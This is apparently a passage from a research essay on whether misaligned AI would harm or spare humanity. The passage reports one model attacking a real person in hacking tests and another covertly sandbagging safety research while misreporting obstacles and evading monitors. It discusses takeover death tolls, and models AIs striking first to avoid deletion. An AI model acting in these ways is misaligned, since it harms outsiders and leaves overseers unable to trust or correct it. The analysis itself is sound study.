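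Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise, so it might have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a written summary, because the full record becomes too long for the model to process. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

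After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions.

They then added a section instructing the model not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The explicit order prevented most of the attacks, whereas information about a human victim had prevented none. This looks more like imperfect obedience than concern for people. The three remaining attacks are also a difficulty for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. They expect plain-English memories like this summary to guide an agent, yet the model attacked even though the summary clearly prohibited it.

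The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. The project contained a file named CLAUDE.md, which people write to instruct AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often took this to mean that the maintainer was an AI. But a human who used such an assistant would have had the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that every one the models used favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the study, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability can't explain this. The researchers call it motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive was to finish the task.

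Other models did similar things. Six of the seven in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with opportunities to attack outsiders:

| Model | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
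|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

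The last column matters as much as the middle one. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical, so a more capable model with the same attitude might go ahead. The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognise that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because the model concluded in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might be more careful with real targets.

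All these tests involve hacking exercises, in which the model is assigned to attack, so models may treat people better in other work. But Anthropic said the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents", according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

In the rule for comparing mechanisms, k stands for a model's concern about harm to people. Mythos 5's k looks positive judging by its answers to questions, but close to zero judging by its conduct in the middle of a difficult task. If a model's concern for people depends this much on what it is doing, talking to it will not reveal how it would behave if it tried to take power.

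### GPT-6 Astra and the quiet objection

In the second case, a model may have had too many moral scruples, or scruples about the wrong things. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research. It abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary preliminary steps and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. One project to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly once the researchers switched to another model.

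OpenAI published its findings in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026). OpenAI prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

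Open refusals account for little of this gap. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, leaving out the runs in which Astra refused outright reduced the gap from 6 percentage points to 5, and leaving out those in which its written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help reduced it to 4.7. When OpenAI left out every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75.

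Astra's doubts were therefore closely associated with its poor work, even where it never wrote down a decision to do less. The doubts may not have caused the poor work, since the tasks that raised them could have differed in other ways. But telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits the idea that it was worried about doing harm. In one experiment on training models to evade monitoring, Astra withheld a code fix because the fix might help the experiment succeed, and did not tell the researchers.

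OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Safety researchers often have to build dangerous-looking things to study them, and a model that has learned to avoid such things may also avoid this work, without recognizing its purpose. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon described Astra as uncomfortable with training other models to break their rules. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have just said that it didn't want to help.

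His objection bears directly on the claim about human decency. Many decent people who are given work they think is wrong, but are afraid to refuse, do it slowly and badly. If Astra's behaviour resembles theirs, a human-like conscience can make an AI less cooperative, because cooperation includes keeping agreements and not misleading one's partners. Open refusal is a much smaller problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested four earlier models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed cases, though two Claude models frequently refused to take part.

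Covert objections would become more dangerous as models got better at concealing them. Mowshowitz notes OpenAI's report that, in some tests, the later GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### What models do without safety training

Anthropic and OpenAI had both given these models alignment training, so neither case directly shows how an AI behaves when nobody has tried to make it safe. The safeguards missing from the hacking exercise are an extra layer of protection around the model, and running without them does not change its trained character.

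The two cases also support different conclusions. In the Mythos 5 case, Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the behaviour came from training that favours completing tasks, though their evidence is indirect. Companies would train a model this way even if they had never worried about safety, because customers pay for finished work. An AI without alignment training would be under the same pressure to finish, with less to counteract it, and would probably behave at least as badly. That inference fails if alignment training made no difference on such tasks, or made the behaviour worse.

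Astra's safety training may itself have caused the problem. IT之家 reports that the gap between the two kinds of task grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and that one automatic grader gave covert underperformance relatively good marks in certain tests. OpenAI has not established that this grader was the cause. If some part of the safety training was responsible, a model without that training might have done the research properly. It might also have worked just as diligently for someone who wanted an AI to evade monitoring for worse reasons.

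Evidence from less heavily trained models only modestly supports the idea that AI is decent by default. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's blackmail came largely from the pretrained model, and that later training had failed to suppress it. If they are right, Claude learned the bad conduct from human text and lost it through deliberate training, the reverse of what the optimists expect. Wang and colleagues found that training on bad examples also corrupts models that have had no safety training, so safety training is not what makes a model's decent character fragile.

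In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models while varying how much the training text said about AIs behaving well or badly. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion adjustable connections each. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their score on a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

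This result suggests that a model learns how to treat people partly from what humans have written about AIs, not just from how humans treat each other. Much of that writing is about machines that turn on their makers. A company could add stories about AIs that treat people well to the training data, but doing so to make the model safe would be a special safety measure.

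## The claim that sparing humanity would cost almost nothing

An AI may learn only a faint concern for people from human writing. Some optimists think that would be enough to protect humanity, because a superintelligence could have nearly everything it wanted and still leave Earth alone. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told a summit that most resources are in space and not in "our thin film of biosphere". In *The Limits to AIs*, Bardi similarly expects AIs to find much better energy supplies in space and perhaps leave most of Earth to humans.

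### How small the share is

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. By the time this light has travelled the distance to Earth, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc of area πr². Its share of the sunlight is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or roughly one part in two billion, which comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. A superintelligence might build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun that catches all its light. If it left a gap so that Earth stayed lit, it would lose only that share of its power.

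This puts B extremely close to S in the rule for comparing mechanisms. If complete control is worth 100 to the AI, everything except Earth's sunlight is worth 99.999999955. An AI certain of success would then spare people if its concern for them, kH, was as little as 0.000000045, compared with the 40 required in the earlier example.

### The billionaire's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but denies that humanity is therefore safe. Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light, and the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion is $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but he does not hand it to anyone who asks. Whether he buys a $77 cookie depends on whether he wants it, not on his wealth, since many people with far less money could buy one too.

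An AI that cared nothing for people would lose a little by leaving the gap and gain nothing, so it would close the gap. People could not count on random generosity either. If Arnault gave $77 to one thing after another, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more possible things to spend it on. An AI that did care about people would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, around 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

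Yudkowsky's reply succeeds against arguments that rely only on the size of space. If the AI gives no weight to human survival (k = 0), even a tiny gain from Earth's sunlight is a reason to take it. The reply does not settle what happens when k is slightly above zero.

Perhaps the AI would not want all that sunlight. Yudkowsky answers that if OpenAI built an AI that went off to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and left everyone alone, the company would call it a failure and build another. As an example of persistence, he points to a security test in which OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a server and retrieve a secret, but the server failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the server and had it print the secret. Persistence on one task is very different from wanting all of a star's energy. But a single powerful AI that did want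 that much could use up the sunlight unless other AIs stopped it.

### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no concern for people would kill them for resources. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied in a comment that the question was whether an AI would have no concern at all. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and would also spend far more than that to respect gods they don't think exist.

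By kindness, Christiano means the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. Humans are the only example we have of minds this intelligent, and he thinks they would spend more than a millionth. He therefore finds it strange to be confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth. Training would hardly select against such a tiny amount of kindness, because it costs so little. Messy preferences also give kindness more chances to appear. If a mind had 1,000 independent preferences and each had a 0.1% chance of favouring weaker creatures, the chance that at least one did would be

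1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Soares and Yudkowsky deny that preferences are independent in this way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that people who want to preserve nature might still remove its most agonising parasites if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to change them. It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever. It might also decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. They do not predict any of these outcomes, and think it more likely that an AI would never develop a concern for humans.

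Soares raised a similar point with Christiano by asking how humans would treat a young alien species. He guessed that humans would teach the aliens about friendship instead of giving them what they wanted. Christiano replied that most people would try something else if the aliens hated the proposed help, and that a helper doesn't need a perfect theory of what others want to see that they don't want to be killed. Soares conceded that he was now more inclined to think an AI would keep existing people and warp them to suit its preferences, though he still did not expect it to treat them well.

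Christiano's answer is convincing if the AI listens to the people it is helping. But it might not, given that Mythos 5 kept attacking a maintainer it could recognise as a real person.

### What the sunlight figure leaves out

An AI could use the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains most of the matter within four light-years, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed depends on the energy contained in its mass. An AI might therefore want to take the Sun apart, and sparing it would mean giving up a whole star. A star is still a trivial share of what the AI could eventually have. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion. If each has a hundred billion stars, the Sun would be one star in 4 × 10²⁰.

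Delay matters more, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, and an AI that sets out later will never get to some of them. An AI would start with the mines, factories and power stations on Earth, and it would expand faster if it did not have to keep the planet habitable. Soares, citing the figure from memory, says that burning the living matter on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

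During that month, the main threat to people might be waste heat and pollution. Christiano considers the by-products of rapid industrial growth much more important than a Dyson sphere. A rough calculation shows why. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If industry released as much heat on Earth as the planet absorbs from the Sun, the temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The average surface temperature would go from 15°C to nearly 70°C, even without any change in the atmosphere. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of around 2 × 10¹³ watts, and that rate would have to double only about 13 times to reach this point. An AI could kill nearly everyone this way without intending to. To avoid it, the AI would have to slow down, move its industry into space or put people in shelters.

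Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Killing them could be easier than watching them all. One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. That may be true once the AI is fully in control, but during a struggle for power it might have no guards to spare. Christiano thinks a weaker AI could kill many people because it had no other reliable way to stop them.

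A month's delay can also be much more expensive than a billionth:

- **Competition.** If several AIs are racing to expand and their industries double every month, one that pauses for a month will be half the size of its rivals. Christiano thought conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
- **Impatience.** An AI that values everything 1% less for each month it has to wait would lose 1% of the total value, ten million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also gain less from a slow takeover and be readier to accept a deal.

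An AI might also simply never get round to saving people, as human organisations often neglect their smallest priorities.

Another objection is that an AI might care slightly about people and still prefer the resources it would give up to spare them. Even a billionth of 4 billion galaxies is four galaxies. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued by analogy that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

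Whether it would do so depends on how it values more of the same thing. Let w be the value it places on humanity's survival. If every galaxy is worth 1 to it, however many it has, w must be more than 4. If its enjoyment of G galaxies grows only as ln G, so that each new one matters less than the last, giving up four costs it

ln(4 × 10⁹) − ln(4 × 10⁹ − 4) ≈ 10⁻⁹

and a w of just over a billionth is enough.

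Greenblatt answered that he was not assuming diminishing returns of this kind. He defines slight caring as being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that billionth could achieve. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. That seems right, but most people would not call their objection to doing so slight. It is easy to see why an AI that cared slightly in his sense would save people, but this definition makes it harder to be confident that an AI would care that much.

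### How many people would die

Greenblatt, who calls his notes speculative and low-effort, estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He counts changing someone drastically without their informed consent as death. His estimate combines three causes:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
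| AIs that want to kill people or drastically alter them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The extinction figures add up to roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people killed to about half.

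The figure for industrial expansion is fairly low because he thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. Much of that motive comes from outside parties that might reward the AI for sparing humanity. These could be aliens it meets later, or distant civilisations with which it makes an "acausal" trade, in which the two sides cannot communicate, so each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. When asked to divide the motive between such trade and the AI's own kindness, he suggested 60% and 40%.

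Estimates of how likely AIs are to spare humanity differ, and nobody has data that could decide between them. A reader replying on Redwood Research's site put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%, and the chance of it caring because of preferences picked up in training at only about 1%. They reasoned that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people in the right way, it probably would not have taken over. Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than one part in ten billion on keeping people alive, and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to 35%. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* bases its hopes on AIs seeing some practical benefit in preserving humanity, and puts the chance of survival at 10–40%.

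John Clark Levin (2026) disputes the middle of Greenblatt's range. He expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. If it takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die on average. His best argument is that people would fight back as the oceans boiled, which would give an AI that had been willing to let them live a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to limit the damage until they fail, after which deaths rise very quickly.

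Levin compares this to airliner accidents, which usually kill nobody but, when they do kill, often kill everyone on board. The comparison is weaker than the argument about resistance, because an AI, unlike a crash, might aim for a particular number of survivors. But resistance is a serious problem for the idea that sparing people would barely delay the AI, because the estimates of a month's delay assume that it already has people under control, and getting to that point could kill billions.

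### Survival on a reserve

An AI could spare everyone without making or keeping any agreement with them, which would not be cooperation. Greenblatt doesn't count it as a takeover when AIs gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deal, so all the survivors in his estimates have lost power without such a deal. They might live in shelters on a ruined planet, since keeping people alive takes fewer resources than preserving the biosphere. Or the AI might scan their brains and run them as computer programs, which Greenblatt thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

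*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a more comfortable version. Farm animals suffer because people get something out of them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so would lack that reason to mistreat them. If it cared about them even slightly, it could give them an excellent life on a tiny share of the universe, though they would never get a larger share or the power to demand one. A commenter called this balance very fragile, because the AI would let people die out if it valued them a little less and would share real power with them if it valued them a little more.

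Sharing power would require an AI to give up far more than sparing humanity would. Suppose people wanted half of the reachable galaxies. With S at 100, cooperating would be worth only 50 to an AI that valued every galaxy equally. If the AI was certain it could seize the rest, kH would have to be at least 50 to stop it. A kH of only 0.0000001 would be enough for it to give up a billionth of the galaxies. An AI with a kH between those two figures would take control first and then keep people alive.

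## The claim that trade and law would keep the peace

Even an AI that could take control would have no reason to do so if it could gain more by trading with people. Some economists and legal scholars think trade could be the better option even for an AI that cares nothing for people and does every job better than they do, as long as the law protects property and enforces agreements.

### Why an AI that is better at everything might still trade

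Suppose an AI and a person each have ten hours a day for making medicine or repairing machines. In an hour, the AI can make 100 doses or do 50 repairs. The person can make one dose or do two repairs, so the AI is far better at both.

Each repair takes the AI time in which it could have made two doses. It takes the person time in which they could have made only half a dose. The person gives up less for each repair, and economists call this a comparative advantage. The AI gains by buying repairs for anything under two doses each, and the person gains by selling them for anything over half a dose. Suppose the person sells ten repairs a day at one dose each:

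| | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 900 doses and 50 repairs | 5 doses and 10 repairs |
| With trade | 910 doses and 50 repairs | 10 doses and 10 repairs |

The person now spends the whole day on repairs and keeps half of them. The AI has ten fewer repairs to do, which frees twelve minutes. It uses that time to make 20 more doses and gives ten of them to the person in exchange.

The example does not show that the person can live on what they earn. The AI will never pay more than two doses for a repair, so 20 repairs a day can bring in at most 40 doses. If the AI learns to do 500 repairs an hour, it gives up only a fifth of a dose per repair, and the person's 20 repairs bring in at most four doses. The person would do better to make ten doses of medicine a day, but would still go hungry if a day's food costs 15. Both sides would still gain from trade, because there is always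 something the person gives up less to produce than the AI does.

The example also doesn't show that the AI would rather trade than steal. Trade brings it ten extra doses a day. If it could make 30 doses a day with the land and energy that keep the person alive, it would gain by seizing them, unless it lost more than 20 doses a day by doing so. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, states this condition generally: theft is worthwhile when the property is worth more than the resources needed to steal it plus whatever the owner would have produced. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an AI could get rid of people and replace them with a better trading partner.

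### Horses, and wages after AGI

Sotala and Yampolskiy take an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. In 1901, Britain had 3.25 million working horses, which ploughed fields, pulled wagons and carried soldiers. By 1924, the internal combustion engine had taken over much of this work, and fewer than two million working horses remained. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job. But that wage would not have paid for the horse's feed, let alone breeding its replacement.

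Unlike horses, people can own land and shares, and they can vote for benefits. People whose skills became worthless would therefore not necessarily starve. But they would depend on their property and political rights, and so on the willingness of more powerful parties to respect them.

Economists disagree about how low wages would go. Average wages have risen alongside automation over the past two centuries. Barnett (2025) argues that AGI may break this pattern in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. By AGI he means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Earlier machines left some jobs that only people could do. If companies could manufacture workers, they might keep adding them until one more worker produced very little.

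A textbook formula shows how this could happen. Let output depend on the number of workers L, human or artificial, and on a fixed amount of land T:

Y = L^0.6 × T^0.4

The wage is what one more worker adds to output, or 0.6 × (T/L)^0.4. If AI multiplies the number of workers by a thousand on the same land, the wage falls by a factor of 1,000^0.4, or about 16. Inventions that made the economy 16 times as productive would cancel the fall. So wages fall unless technology raises them at least as fast as the added workers lower them.

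The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about average wages. In the model of Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, computers can do every kind of work, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. A person whose work computers also do earns

W = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to reproduce the most demanding work the person can do, and A is what the economy produces with one more unit of computing power. Since computing power is never free, wages do not fall to zero. Restrepo finds that they end up higher on average than before AGI.

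He also explains why people and AIs would not simply specialise, as many accounts of comparative advantage suggest. If people did all the repairs and computers made all the medicine, the growing stock of computers would make more and more medicine while the number of repairs stayed the same. An economy that needed both would move computers into repairs too.

People might keep some jobs because nobody thinks them worth automating. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy production as an example. He expects computers to take over all such work. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, could stay at its present size without slowing growth, and some of it may remain human. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that AI will leave most human work alone, but the paper claims only that some of it may remain human.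 The remaining jobs would pay less than the cost of the computing power needed to automate them, since otherwise someone would automate them.

Meanwhile labour's share of total income would shrink towards zero. Restrepo quotes estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers the economy could one day have. Eight billion brains could together perform up to 8 × 10²⁷, so labour would earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

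Barnett and Restrepo contradict each other less than it seems, because average earnings can rise while people whose work is cheap to reproduce earn too little to live on. Restrepo also assumes that computing power, and the energy it needs, can grow without limit, whereas in the land formula something people need stays scarce. His model assumes a competitive market, in which everyone gets paid for what they contribute and nobody steals.

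Good wages in the meantime would not settle whether trade would keep the peace. The economist Anton Korinek says in his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* that wages probably rise until automation reaches some threshold and then suddenly collapse. Even in the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, pay for cognitive work in 2030 is only 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, and pay in other occupations grows faster than it otherwise would.

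### Hanson's retirement plan

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects robots to become better than humans at almost every task, though perhaps not for centuries. Nearly all income from work would then go to the robots or their owners. He thinks people could still live well off their property, as retired people do.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) says that when he asked his students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak, stupid ones that would be easy to kill. He disagreed with them, and with a group of experts who had told him that robots must above all have the right values. He argues that people choosing a country to retire to look for low prices, company they like and protection from theft and violence. They do not look for sickly inhabitants or study how citizens answer surveys about their values. Similarly, he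 argues, if AIs got what they wanted through trade, people would not need to care much what the AIs wanted.

The comparison with retirement gives the claim some support, since working people could join together and take the savings of everyone over 70, and they don't. But old people can vote, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas an AI has no reason to expect to become a retired human.

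One reader of Hanson's post asked why engineers who could make an AI value obeying the law would not give it other good values too. If they can't give it other good values, it is unclear why they could make it value obeying the law. Another reader thought that markets had been fair only when something stopped the powerful from cheating, so the law would have to prevent any one AI from gaining control of everything.

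In a mailing-list exchange thirteen years earlier, Hanson (1996) said that in the worst case, people would hunt down and kill an AI that harmed them, and that they might kill all its kin if that was not enough of a deterrent. Like the pitchforks of Waser's villagers, this threat deters an AI only while people can still hurt it.

An AI could also ruin people without breaking the law. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that it could sell them addictive products or talk them into a series of voluntary but bad bargains, until they owned almost nothing. A retired person with a large pension is similarly vulnerable to a very persuasive financial adviser. Human law already restricts fraud and some kinds of selling, but to apply it, judges would have to recognise manipulation that the victim had not noticed.

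Someone also has to enforce the law. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that once AIs hold great power, neither people nor simpler machines could keep the dangerous ones in check, so the police would have to include powerful AIs that reliably side with people. But the law was meant to make building such AIs unnecessary. They add that the approach needs time, and would fail if a small group of AIs became dominant before anyone had integrated them into society.

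### Whether AIs would police each other

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* has the best answer to the problem of enforcement. Its author had assumed that law would protect people only while AIs were about as weak as people, but came to partly agree with Hanson. On this account, law works because nearly everyone has committed in advance to side with the victim, so a strong party that attacks a weak one faces a stronger coalition. The victim's own strength hardly matters, so the arrangement could protect even people who had none.

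The coalition holds together for two reasons that don't depend on human kindness. First, anyone who wants to break the law on a large scale has to recruit a majority without being reported, and everyone they approach has a reason to report them. Second, a majority that robs one minority sets a precedent, so its members can no longer be sure that they won't be the next victims.

Suppose people own 1% of the world's wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs took the 1% and divided it in proportion to what they already had, each would become about 1% richer. An AI would do better not to join in if it thought the theft raised its own chance of losing everything by more than about 1%. The AIs would have even less to gain from the theft if people's share became smaller.

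But the AIs might see no such risk, just as most meat-eaters do not expect other meat-eaters to cheat them. To address this, the post recommends blurring the line between humans and AIs, with many kinds of AI, mixtures of human and machine, and plenty of trade and friendship between the two groups. It warns strongly against giving them separate laws.

None of this would restrain an AI with more power than everyone else combined, because it would be a majority by itself. A few very powerful AIs could also conspire more easily than millions could. The author admits that human societies are poor evidence, since empathy may explain some of the peace that the argument credits to law. Criminals and hated minorities are a better test, because few people would feel bad about robbing them. The author thinks law usually protects them somewhat, but had not looked into it closely.

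### Salib and Goldstein's payoff tables

The argument so far assumes that the law protects both sides, but the law currently treats an AI as its owner's property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*) that this makes conflict more likely.

An owner may retrain or delete an AI at any time, and the police will support the owner. Owners often have good reason to do so. For example, an AI whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that foresees its deletion has a reason to strike first, which gives people who foresee this a reason to delete it sooner.

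Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, model this as a game between AI and humanity. Each can ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

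This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not the exact figures. That order assumes that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation could be a different game, such as one in which each side would prefer peace if it trusted the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

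Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. They argue that giving AIs only a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed would not help much either. Suppose such a right left an obedient AI with 1,500 and people with 3,500. The AI would obey, since fighting would bring it only 1,000. But if an unanswered attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would work. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, leaving themselves less than 2,999. They would do better to ignore the AI and get 3,000, and it would then attack them.

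A right of this kind also takes from people whatever it gives the AI, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep respecting it. But both sides gain from a contract. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. Without a court, each side would be tempted to take what the other provided and give nothing back. If a court makes cheaters pay damages, both sides do better by trading honestly.

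Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make enforceable contracts, as companies can. AIs would also need the right to own property, or anyone could confiscate their earnings. They would need the right to sue those who harmed them as well, or people could extort good terms by threatening to destroy them. A contract never to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein hope instead that a very large number of small contracts would make attacking unprofitable.

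In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. That is tiny compared with 5,000, but the two sides can trade again and again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI trades | 0 and 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The figure of 1,667 assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as a gain today. If the AI values future gains less, trade may never be worth enough to keep the peace, though Salib and Goldstein say that it would generally just take more exchanges. By the formula for repeated games, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight the AI gives to the next exchange. This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of exchanges is enough. The condition is easier to meet if the two sides trade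 often. With one exchange a day, the AI would have to value next year at 80% or more of this year, but with a thousand a day, it could value tomorrow at just 55% of today.

Trade does not remove the danger of war by mistrust, either. In the second table, an AI that expects people to attack should still attack first, since it would get 1,000 instead of 0. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to the AI and it thinks people will attack with probability r. It does better to trade only if

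6,000(1 − r) > 1,000r + 5,000(1 − r)

which means that r must be below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, r can be as high as 83%. Salib and Goldstein see this as another use for legal rights, because granting them would be a sign that people intended to keep the peace.

Proponents of the claim that trade would keep the peace cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traditionally traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. These results make it plausible that trade changes people's incentives. But none of these groups could have replaced its trading partners with copies of itself, as an AI might.

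### Where their argument stops

Giving AIs these rights to prevent a war would be a special safety measure. Without it, the first table would still apply, and the predicted outcome there is that both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein's article is therefore an argument against doing nothing, even though it makes the most detailed case for peace through trade.

The rights might also arise for convenience. Companies could find that an AI does business more easily with its own bank account, and lawmakers could allow it. Salib and Goldstein consider whether rights would emerge on their own because they are so valuable to both sides. They doubt it, because judges are unlikely to ignore the written law and AI companies are unlikely to provide bank accounts for obsolete models they could delete.

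Their argument also has a limit that no law could remove. They divide AIs into three groups by power. People can control low-power AIs without granting them anything. High-power AIs can defeat humanity with almost no risk or loss, and gain nothing from trading with it. If the first AI that people consider for rights is high-power, they write, "We are dead either way." Rights make a difference only to moderate-power AIs, which might lose a war and could still gain from trade.

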